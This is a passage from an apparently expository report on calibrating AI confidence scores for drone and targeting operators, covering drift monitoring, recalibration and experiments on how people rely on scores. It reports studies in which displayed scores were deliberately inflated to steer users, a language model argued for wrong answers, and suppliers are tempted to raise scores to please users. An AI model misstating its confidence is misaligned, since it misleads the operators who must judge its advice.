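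No method was best on every dataset. The new method was off by 2.1 points on one version of CIFAR-10 but by 12.4 on handwritten digits, where averaging the model's confidence was off by 2.0. On satellite images, errors ranged from 2.3 to 22.2 points depending on the method. A developer without labels cannot tell which of these cases applies. Such estimates are good enough to prompt a check, but an error of 6 points is too large for correcting a score that is 2 points above the threshold for acting.

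### Updating as late labels arrive

The correction can be updated as new outcomes are confirmed. Gupta and Ramdas do this by adjusting the two constants in Platt scaling after each confirmed outcome. They prove that, however the data change, the log loss over time will be almost as low as with the best fixed pair of constants chosen in hindsight.

The best fixed pair may still be poor, so a second step, called tracking, applies histogram binning with ten bins and updates it after every outcome.

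They tested this on four public data tables, sorted so that the cases changed gradually, for example from younger to older bank customers. Continuous updating gave a lower calibration error than a fixed correction, and adding tracking gave the lowest error on all four. But tracking counts old and new outcomes equally, so it responds slowly to sudden changes. If a bin holds 400 old predictions, 90% of them right, and 100 new ones, 60% of them right, tracking still gives 84%.

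Gupta and Ramdas also offer a version whose guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. It randomises the scores slightly so that the opponent cannot predict them. With ten bins, however, it guarantees only that the expected calibration error will be at most 25 points after 10,000 outcomes and 7 points after a million. Later work also uses far more labels than a military unit is likely to have. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) tested its method on a stream of 200,000 labelled images, made by replaying 2,000 images 100 times.

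In Gupta and Ramdas's procedure, each outcome is known before the next prediction. But damage assessments that arrive three days late may describe weather that has passed. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured the effect of delay on numerical forecasts. In one test, the average error was 0.56 when the true values arrived after one step and 0.89 when they arrived after half the forecast period. The original model's error was 2.56, so the true values still helped considerably when they arrived late.

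Storing the sensing conditions with every detector output can limit the problems caused by late confirmation. If a vehicle seen in fog on Monday is confirmed on Thursday, when the weather is clear, the confirmation can then be used to update the correction for fog.

### Multicalibration from weak labels

Sometimes a unit has confirmed many targets but hardly any non-targets, because people rarely report ordinary trucks. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* shows how to check calibration within groups using confirmed targets, unlabelled objects and the overall share of targets.

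Suppose a model has scored 1,000 unlabelled objects, and 100 of them are night detections with a score of 80%. If the scores are right, 80 of these are targets. Suppose also that 20% of all the objects, or 200, are targets, and that 20% of confirmed targets are night detections with this score. That suggests only 40 of the 100 night detections are targets, so their score should be 40%. The procedure corrects such gaps one at a time, like the multicalibration loop in the previous section.

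The corrected score depends directly on the assumed share of targets. If the true share is 10% instead of 20%, the score should be 20%. The confirmed targets must also be a random sample of all targets. If patrols mostly confirm vehicles by day, night detections will be too rare among the confirmed targets and their corrected scores will be too low.

On four tabular datasets, estimates from confirmed positives and unlabelled cases mostly agreed with estimates from full labels. Corrections based on weak labels also improved calibration on photographs of faces and written comments, though ordinary Platt scaling fitted to weak labels was often as good as the new procedure. The researchers made the weak labels from fully labelled data, which is easier than working with a unit's own records. The method handles only yes-or-no questions, so it could cover "target or not" but not a choice among four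 vehicle types.

### Monitoring and repair

Drift is best documented in hospitals. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. Calibration drifted in all four, often before researchers could detect any change in discrimination. Missing inputs and late data gave early warning, while checks based on patient outcomes had to wait until those outcomes were recorded. The military equivalents might be dropped frames, a change of lens or a new software version, all of which a system can log without ground truth.

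*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted whether patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 in New York would be alive after 28 days. Treatments and the mix of patients changed quickly during the first wave, and the predictions lost calibration. The researchers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moving forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the models whenever the error passed a threshold. The updated models stayed calibrated through the later waves and always did better than the original versions.

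That result depended on thousands of patients whose survival the hospitals could establish within weeks. A drone unit will rarely be able to confirm so many outcomes so quickly, so it has to choose which few cases to check. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes using signals that need no labels, such as a change in the model's average uncertainty, to decide when to check more cases. The system draws those cases at random from recent outputs and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit exceeds a tolerance, here 20%, people take over until engineers have restored an earlier version or retrained the model.

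They tested this with delayed labels on tissue images from several hospitals:

| Response to drift | Violations of the error tolerance | Recovery time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Chosen responses, without the error limit | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Chosen responses, with the error limit | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

The last two rows are the more useful comparison, because an alarm that triggers no response was bound to do badly. The random checks removed the remaining violations and shortened recovery by about a third, at a moderate extra cost. The limit applies to the overall error rate, not to the scores, and it is loose when there are few checks. If 100 random checks find ten errors, a standard one-time bound shows only that the error rate is below about 22%, and a limit that has to hold continuously is looser still.

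Okunola reports in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that US and European authorities urge hospitals to monitor their models but do not specify how to detect drift. *A next-generation prediction risk model for acute myocardial infarction* proposes recalibrating when the ratio of observed to predicted events changes by 20%, but does not test this rule on drifting data. That tolerance would be too wide for scores near 90%, since accuracy could fall from 90% to 73% without triggering recalibration.

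### What to display before and after the repair

Drift is usually easier to detect than to repair, so for a time the unit will know that the score is wrong without having a better one. Leaving the old score on the screen is hard to defend. With the 9-to-1 losses from the first section, an operator who acts on a 90% score when the true probability is 70% loses 2.7 units on average, compared with 0.7 for holding back.

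If random checks have produced a rough estimate, the display can show that instead, for example "about 70% (35 of 50 recent checks correct)". The heart attack study similarly recommends replacing raw probabilities with broad priority bands and their observed rates. If there are too few checks for even a rough estimate, it is better to withhold the score, as in untested conditions. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* goes further for clinical systems, recommending suspension whenever required inputs are missing or performance falls outside preset limits.

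Recalibrating a model can cause new errors if operators aren't told about it. Suppose a crew wants to send a patrol whenever a label is at least 65% likely to be right. The crew has learned from experience that labels scored at 90% are right about 70% of the time, so it sends a patrol whenever the screen shows 90%. A developer then corrects the scores, and the same kinds of vehicles now show 70%. The new scores are more accurate, but a crew that still waits for 90% will stop sending patrols to vehicles that deserve them. If the correction had raised the scores instead, the crew would send too many patrols.

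The developer should therefore announce the change before it takes effect, show the scale's version on the screen, and update any written thresholds at the same time. If the correction depends only on the old score, a short table can show the crew that the old 90% is now 70%. Continuous updating makes this impossible because the scale shifts after every confirmed case. In Gupta and Ramdas's tests on real data, refitting the correction at intervals worked almost as well as continuous updating, so a unit could collect confirmed cases and change the scale on an announced date.

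## What does a wrong score do to the person who reads it?

In experiments, most people did not notice when a confidence score was wrong, and telling them about the error did not improve their decisions. They did learn to allow for it when they saw the right answer after every case.

### Scores ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got about 65% of these photographs right. For each photograph, participants chose a city, saw an AI's choice with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer.

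The "AI" was a script that always got 70% of the photographs right. Its confidence scores averaged 70% for a third of the participants, 80% for another third and 60% for the rest. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the average. Everyone did 10 practice photographs, answered questions about the AI and then did 30 more photographs. They never learned the right answers.

| Average score shown | 60% | 70% | 80% |
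|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's answer | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Under-reliance | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Gain in accuracy over the first answers | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

Over-reliance here means switching to a wrong answer from the AI. The 41% cannot be a share of all 30 photographs, because the AI was wrong on only nine of them, but the definition doesn't make clear what it is a share of. Under-reliance seems to count every correct AI answer that a participant did not switch to, even if they had chosen the same city from the start. If people had really rejected 73% of the correct advice, they would have been wrong on at least 15 photographs, yet they ended up right about 77% of the time. The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the percentages.

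People lost 4.7 of the 11.9 points they could have gained when the scores were ten points too high, and 5.4 when the scores were ten points too low. All three groups still did better with the AI than without it. A likely reason for the losses is that people compare the AI's score with their own confidence. Someone who is 75% sure of Chicago will probably keep that answer if the screen shows "New York, 70%", but may switch to New York if the same prediction is shown with a score of 80%.

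Most people in both the overconfident-AI and underconfident-AI groups thought the scores were about right. Only 26% of the first group and 29% of the second chose correctly when asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, while guessing would have given 33%. Average trust in the AI was close to 5 on a 7-point scale in all three groups and did not differ significantly between them. A survey that asks operators whether they trust a display would therefore have missed the problem.

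They also had little chance of noticing. Without the right answers, they could compare the AI only with their own opinion. Even knowing the right answers to the ten practice photographs would not have been enough, because an AI that is 80% accurate in the long run gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

### Warning people about the error

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people a page to read before the practice photographs, stating whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they understood it. They saw the right answer after each practice photograph, and the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice. The 30 photographs that followed again came without answers.

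This time, 74% of the people with the overconfident AI and 76% of those with the underconfident one described their AI correctly. Since the page had told them the answer, this mostly measures whether they remembered it. Their decisions were hardly any better.

| | Overconfident, no warning | Overconfident, warning | Underconfident, no warning | Underconfident, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
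| Switches to the AI's answer | 70% | 46% | 40% | 45% |
| Over-reliance | 41% | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Under-reliance | 73% | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7.2 points | 8.0 points | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |

After the warning, people with the overconfident AI accepted less of the wrong advice but also less of the correct advice, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. People with the underconfident AI trusted its answers less, even though they had learned that it was right more often than its scores suggested and so should have trusted it more. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, seeing too much confidence as arrogance and too little as a lack of skill.

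The wording of the warning may also have affected the result. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the real one. Someone who took 20 points off an 80% score would treat it as 60%, and the warned group did switch about as rarely as people who were shown scores of around 60%. But the wording cannot explain the result for the underconfident AI. That warning also described a 20-point gap, and adding 20 points to a 60% score should have made people switch much more often.

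The experiment was too small to show that warnings are useless. With 42 people per group, the 0.8-point improvement for the overconfident AI has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true effect could range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 4. The two experiments also recruited participants separately.

A comparison within the second experiment is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to an AI. People who were warned about overconfident scores gained 8.0 points, while people who saw scores that matched the AI's accuracy gained 12.5. A developer who knows that the scores are ten points too high should therefore subtract the ten points before displaying them instead of asking operators to do it. A warning makes more sense when the developer knows only that the scores have become unreliable, but in that case it may be safer to withhold the scores.

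### Effects on people's own confidence

An operator's doubts are a safeguard against bad advice, and the AI's scores can weaken those doubts. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment by some of the same researchers, in which 270 people predicted other people's incomes in three rounds of 40 cases. They worked alone in the first round, with an AI in the second, and alone again in the third. In each round they stated how confident they were.

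Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's in the second round and stayed closer to it in the third, when the AI was gone. The shift was smaller among those who learned after each decision whether it was right. A shift in confidence is a problem if accuracy does not change to match. If the effect also occurs with images, an analyst who has worked for weeks with an overconfident detector may be too sure of their own judgement even when the detector is switched off.

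### Labelling single cases as calibrated

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger effect, but they changed more than calibration. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered first, then saw a simulated AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study got about 26% right on their own. It gave its confidence as high, medium or low.

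The researchers labelled each piece of advice by whether its confidence matched its correctness:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | "calibrated" | "miscalibrated" |
| Low confidence | "miscalibrated" | "calibrated" |

Eight puzzles had "calibrated" advice, seven had "miscalibrated" advice, and the other five had medium-confidence advice. Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 points on the "calibrated" puzzles and by 2 points on the "miscalibrated" ones.

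Even a perfectly calibrated AI is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high, and Fregosi and colleagues would label each of those errors "miscalibrated".

Their labels describe discrimination as much as calibration. On the eight "calibrated" puzzles, the AI was always right when its confidence was high and always wrong when it was low, which gives an AUROC of 1. On the seven "miscalibrated" puzzles the pattern was reversed, which gives an AUROC of 0. The 18-point difference is therefore between perfectly sorted advice and perfectly reversed advice. An ordinary overconfident detector is somewhere in between, because it is still right more often when its score is higher. The photograph experiment, which changed only the average level of the scores, is closer to that case, and the loss there was about 5 points.

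Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference in results between the two sets may come from the puzzles themselves. The difference also depends on how much of the advice in each set was right, because wrong advice cannot correct a wrong answer.

The study is better evidence of how much stated confidence influences people. An index of how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one was 0.46 when the AI expressed high confidence and 0.14 when it expressed low confidence. People also rated confident advice as more useful, giving it 2.5 on a 4-point scale, compared with 1.9 for advice with low confidence. The ratings for "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" advice differed by only 0.1. A supplier who designs a display to please its users will therefore be tempted to raise the confidence scores.

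### Learning from the right answers

People can learn to correct for a wrong score if the conditions are good enough. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They said whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help. Each person did this 50 times with one of four AIs, which gave different kinds of score but were all right half the time.

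| AI's scores | Accuracy of people's judgements, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher scores when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

At first, people with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19%, while still accepting 92% of its right answers. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula of the same form as Platt scaling. In it, people gradually adjust two constants, one for their general trust in the AI and one for the weight they give its score. By this model, people at first treated a score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right. By the end, those with the overconfident AI treated it as a 13% chance.

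Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the group shown them, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Most people start by assuming that a higher score means a better answer. According to the model, those who failed to learn dropped that assumption but then ignored the score instead of treating a higher score as a sign of a worse answer.

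The task was much easier than real work because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Li and Steyvers drew the log-odds of each score from one of two bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The centres of the curves were 2 units apart and each had a standard deviation of 0.5. Since the AI was right half the time, the true log-odds for a score with log-odds x are

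$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)}=\frac{(x-\mu_{\text{wrong}})^2-(x-\mu_{\text{right}})^2}{2\times 0.5^2}=8\,(x-c)$$

where c is the midpoint between the two centres. It is 0 for the standard scores, 1 for the overconfident ones and −1 for the underconfident ones.

The factor of 8 means that even the standard scores were far from calibrated. An answer shown at 60% was right about 96% of the time, and one shown at 40% about 4%. The "overconfident" AI was overconfident on average, since its scores averaged about 69% and its accuracy was 50%. But after rounding, its answers at 80% were right about 95% of the time, and its answers at 70% only about 26%. Participants therefore only had to find one cutoff, between 70% and 80%, and anyone who found it could be right in 97% of trials. No cutoff comes close to that accuracy in the earlier example of an overconfident model,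 whose 95% outputs are right 80% of the time.

The AI was also wrong half the time, and people learned of each mistake immediately. If a real system's high-scoring outputs are right 90% of the time, an operator sees only about five errors in 50 such outputs, even if someone checks every one. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if answers came late or not at all. They also note that their participants could not check the AI's claims themselves. Operators often can, which could make real work easier in that respect.

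### How trust recovers after confident errors

A score can be wrong for a while and then become reliable again, for instance after a developer repairs the model. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game that tested how people react to this. Participants saw 60 questions about fictional subjects, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. Each question came with an AI's answer and a confidence score. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result.

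One group saw ordinary scores throughout. A second group saw ten ordinary questions, then five wrong answers with scores of 70% or more, then 45 ordinary questions. In the second group, the average bet was 5 cents instead of 7, and 78% of judgements were right instead of 89%. A third group saw five right answers with scores of 10% to 40% in place of the confident errors. Their bets fell less, but after those five questions they won about 4.2 cents per question, only slightly more than the second group's 4.0 cents. The first group won 5.2 cents.

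Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. The winnings in the table are totals from the 19th question on.

| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Judgements right after question 40 | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
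| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

After five errors, people eventually judged the answers almost as well as people who had seen no errors, but they still bet less. The drop in bets after a single error was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Some of the caution behind this slow recovery was reasonable, though Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the slowness as damage to trust. With the ordinary scores, every answer scored above 55% was right, but the first ten questions would have included only two or three answers scored above 70%. After the five errors, a participant had therefore seen more wrong answers than right ones above 70%. By the end of the game, about 14 of the 19 or so answers scored above 70% had been right, or 74%, so someone who gave all their experience equal weight would still have had reason to bet less. Participants could not know that the fault was over,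 and the experiment did not test whether telling them would have restored their confidence sooner.

Distrust also spread from one kind of question to another. When the confident errors were limited to either mathematics or trivia questions, bets fell by 0.9 cents on the affected kind and by 0.5 cents on the other. A crew that sees a detector make confident mistakes at night may therefore also rely on it less by day, when its scores are sound.

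### When people can discount a bad score

The experiments with dots and bets told people the right answer every time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested people with and without such feedback. Participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model assigned to argue either always for the right answer (the helpful model) or always for a wrong one (the unhelpful model). When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

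Seeing the right answers did not fully protect people either. In the first of four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that a model that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61% of the time on a fifth question, though about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance. People had been very unsure about that question, and operators are also most likely to turn to a score when they are unsure. However, a bare number may be easier to discount, because a language model can give arguments for its answer.

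Even an operator who keeps careful records needs a fair number of confirmed cases to notice that a score is wrong. Suppose again that a model's 95% outputs are right only 80% of the time. A set of 20 confirmed outputs would then contain four errors on average, instead of the one that the score implies. But by chance, only about six in ten such sets would contain four or more errors. In the field, operators often learn the correct answers late and for a biased selection of cases, which makes the problem even harder to notice.

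For operators to learn to correct for an error, it also has to stay the same across conditions. One detector described earlier gave scores that were 45 points too high at night and 5 points too low by day. An operator who learned a single correction would still trust the scores too much at night and would trust them too little by day. They would need a separate correction for each condition, and the spread of distrust in the betting game suggests that people separate conditions only partly.

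Operators can learn to discount a miscalibrated score when the error is large and stable, the scores still separate right outputs from wrong ones, and the right answers arrive quickly. But a developer can also easily recalibrate a score like that. When the error is small or keeps changing, or when operators see few outcomes, neither their experience nor a general warning is likely to make up for it.

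## Does a well-calibrated score improve decisions?

In experiments, people who saw calibrated scores made slightly better decisions at most than people who saw only the AI's answer. Some researchers conclude that calibration is the wrong target and that developers should adjust scores to suit the people who read them.

### The case for calibrated scores

An operator can combine a calibrated score with other information. Suppose the screen shows "tank, 80%", which means odds of 4 to 1. A listening post then reports an engine noise that tanks are three times as likely to make as other vehicles. Multiplying the odds by three gives 12 to 1, or 92%, which is above the 90% threshold from the first section. If labels with this score were right only 60% of the time, the same report would raise the probability to only 82%, and the operator should hold back.

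The multiplication works only if the new evidence is separate from what the model used. An operator who looks at the same image and notices a long gun barrel may count the barrel twice, because the model probably used it too.

Studies of weather forecasts offer some evidence that people benefit from probabilities. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) cites several in which people made better decisions with a calibrated chance of rain than with a plain forecast of rain or no rain.

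### Small gains in experiments

Marusich works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the study tested 445 civilians recruited online. They answered yes-or-no questions about people's income, credit risk or school results, and learned the right answer each time. One group had no AI advice, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with its probability.

Seeing the prediction alone greatly improved people's accuracy. Adding the probability improved it further, by about a quarter as much judging by the test statistics, and this gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Of the 148 people who saw probabilities, seven were more accurate than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only predictions. A second experiment, with 600 people, showed no meaningful difference between four ways of drawing the probabilities.

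A fielded system could not produce these probabilities in the same way. Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each case, ran the model on all of them, and used the known right answers to calibrate and check the results. They write that without those answers the method would be "reckless and naive". They also found that the model was nearly always wrong on cases with a squared error above about 0.25, but this is weak evidence of calibration because it is true of any model on a yes-or-no question.

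Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that scores changed people's trust without making their final decisions more accurate. They asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Some saw a well-calibrated score, worded as "correct N times out of 10". Those people chose the AI's answer more often when its score was above 80%, while people without scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level.

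Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the AI found the same cases hard. Participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Because the question was yes-or-no, the AI was right in most of the disagreements at every level, so someone with no other information should always have taken its answer. The score never changed the best decision, so it could not improve it. The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so it could have missed a small gain.

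Probabilities did not clearly help in a more recent study either. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested them on visual puzzles and on logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the puzzles, people who saw the AI's probabilities for all the options were right 60.5% of the time, the highest rate among four groups with AI help but not significantly above the others. On the logic questions, they were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer.

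The puzzle scores nevertheless contained information that people did not use. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart and had otherwise kept the person's answer. They devised this rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

Experienced players also made little use of scores in a trivia tournament. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) observed 23 players in teams. Each team gave an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and could change its own answer. Confidence did not strongly predict whether a team switched. When teams revised an answer, they cited confidence only 2.2% of the time, and the choices they based on it were right 52.3% of the time. They cited agreement between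 the two systems 54.8% of the time, and those choices were always right.

The teams had good reason to ignore the scores, because the AI systems' scores were not on a common scale. On one question, a system gave the wrong answer "carbon" with 93% confidence, while another gave the right answer "nitrogen" with 87%. The tournament therefore shows how teams responded to poorly calibrated scores, and calibrated ones might have influenced them more. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a model's confidence level also had little effect on trust, while its stated and observed accuracy had more.

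These studies all measured how often people reached the right answer, so mistakes in either direction counted equally. On a yes-or-no question, the AI's preferred answer always has a score of at least 50%, so with equal losses a calibrated score alone never gives a reason to reject it. With the 9-to-1 losses used earlier, an operator should act at a score of 92% but hold back at 85%. Calibrated scores may therefore be more useful to a drone crew than these results suggest, but none of the studies tested decisions with unequal losses.

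### Neglect of base rates

People can also misuse an accurate score through base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. If 1% of women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. Even doctors often give the 80% detection rate when asked for this figure. An operator who reads that a system "detects 80% of tanks" could similarly assume that 80% of the objects it flags are tanks.

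A related problem arises where tanks are rarer than in the test data, which makes the confidence score too high. On the road in the first section, for example, a score of 92% should have been 56%. An operator who knows that tanks are rare there can lower the score, but will probably not lower it far enough.

A biased AI can make people more likely to neglect how rare a disease is. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide, with advice from an AI, whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. When the AI's training data contained too many dengue cases, people were worse at judging when to rely on it, and its bias reinforced their neglect of how rare dengue is.

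Having the software make the adjustment is safer than leaving it to the operator. The display should then show that the score is already adjusted. Otherwise, an operator who remembers that tanks are rare may adjust it again and lower the 56% to 12%.

### Scores altered to offset human habits

If people make poor use of calibrated scores, a developer could show them different scores. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting income. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 7.4 points.

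The researchers first recorded how 246 people responded to the advice. About half the time, people changed neither their answer nor their confidence. The researchers used these records to train one small network to predict whether a person would respond and another to predict how much. They then altered the scores with the formula for Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit of the advised answer's score by one constant (α) and adds another (β). With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. They chose the constants to make the predicted final answers as good as possible, instead of making the scores match how often the advice was correct. The fitted β was large, so even the least certain advice appeared fairly confident.

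In a test with 50 new people per task, half saw the altered scores, which improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat in the United Kingdom, the altered scores raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

Exaggerating the scores probably helped because the advice was much more accurate than the people. People working alone dated 64% of the paintings correctly, while the advice was right for 90%, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped. In the previous section's photograph experiment, the AI was only slightly more accurate than the people, and exaggerated scores made the AI less helpful. Exaggeration would probably do more harm with an AI that is less accurate than its users.

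### Scores aligned with the operator's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even perfectly calibrated scores can prevent a rational person from making the best decisions. They define a rational person as one who never becomes less willing to act when the model's confidence or their own rises.

Suppose a model scores 400 vehicles using infrared images, while an operator watches ordinary video. Decoys look like real tanks on the video, and camouflage nets make the real tanks hard to recognize.

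| Operator's own view | Score 10% | Score 60% | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20 of 200 are tanks (10%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 33% |
| Confident it is a tank | no vehicles | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40% |
| Both | 10% | 60% | 35% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the operator's confidence is a reasonable guide on average. Suppose that sending a patrol to something that is not a tank is as bad as ignoring a tank, so the operator should send a patrol whenever the probability of a tank is above 50%. At a score of 60%, the best policy is to send a patrol when doubtful and not when confident, which gives the right decision for 320 of the 400 vehicles. But a rational operator who sends a patrol when doubtful will also send one when confident, and so will be right for at most 300.

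Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call scores aligned if this conflict never occurs. If h is the person's confidence and b is the model's, perfect alignment requires

$$P(\text{tank}\mid h,b)\le P(\text{tank}\mid h',b')\quad\text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } b\le b'$$

A developer can use multicalibration to calibrate the score under different conditions, including how confident the operator is. The operator states a view first, and the software then shows, for example, 80% to a doubtful operator and 40% to a confident one.

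An operator could also learn the exception from experience, but this takes longer. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that without alignment, a learner may have to work out the best action for every combination of their own confidence and the model's score. With four levels of human confidence and ten possible scores, that is 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, the learner needs only four cutoffs, one for each level of their own confidence.

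The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability and could change their guess. The researchers controlled alignment by biasing which cards players saw.

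When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess than those in the least aligned group. But the groups also saw differently biased cards, so alignment was not the only difference. The theorem cannot explain much of the gap, because a perfectly rational player could have done almost equally well in all three groups.

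A fairer test comes from a fourth group, which saw cards biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but whose scores the researchers had realigned using data from other players. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players were about 2 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Better alignment might help more, but the benefit measured so far from realigning a calibrated score is small.

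### Understated scores as a teaching aid

The confidence score that works best for making decisions with an AI may work poorly for learning to decide without it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images with the right answers as feedback, then 100 with predictions from a classifier that was 94% accurate, and finally 180 with neither.

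The classifier's original scores were too low for its accuracy, because it had learned from human probability estimates. One group saw these scores, another saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only the labels. The table gives the reliability term of the Brier score for people's own estimates; zero means perfect calibration.

| What people saw | Before seeing the AI | After, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
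| Understated scores | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated scores | 0.062 | about the same |
| Labels only | 0.067 | about the same |

Accuracy rose from roughly 70% by about 3 percentage points in all three groups. The novices were far too confident at first, with almost half their estimates at 10% or below or at 90% or above. More than 80% of the recalibrated scores also fell in those ranges. Such extreme scores were justified for a classifier with 94% accuracy, but people with 70% accuracy would be overconfident if they imitated them. The understated scores made people more cautious in general but did not help them tell which cells were hard.

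The experiment measured what people learned, not how well they decided with the AI's help, so it does not show that operators should see understated scores at work. It also covered only one session, so the improvement may not last. But it suggests that no single distortion serves every purpose, since Vodrahalli and colleagues improved immediate answers by raising the scores.

### Should operators see altered scores?

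The most obvious objection to deliberately altering scores is that it misleads people. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede this and say their method is not ready for practical use. The harm is clearest when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. With α = 1 and β = 1, a calibrated 85% appears as 94%, so an operator with a 90% threshold would act when it would be better to hold back. A developer could choose constants to suit that threshold, but they would be wrong for a mission with a different one.

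Altered scores also suit only the people whose habits the developer studied. The replication in the United Kingdom is encouraging, but it involved similar online participants and the same tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, who may be more accurate than the model and may already follow it too readily.

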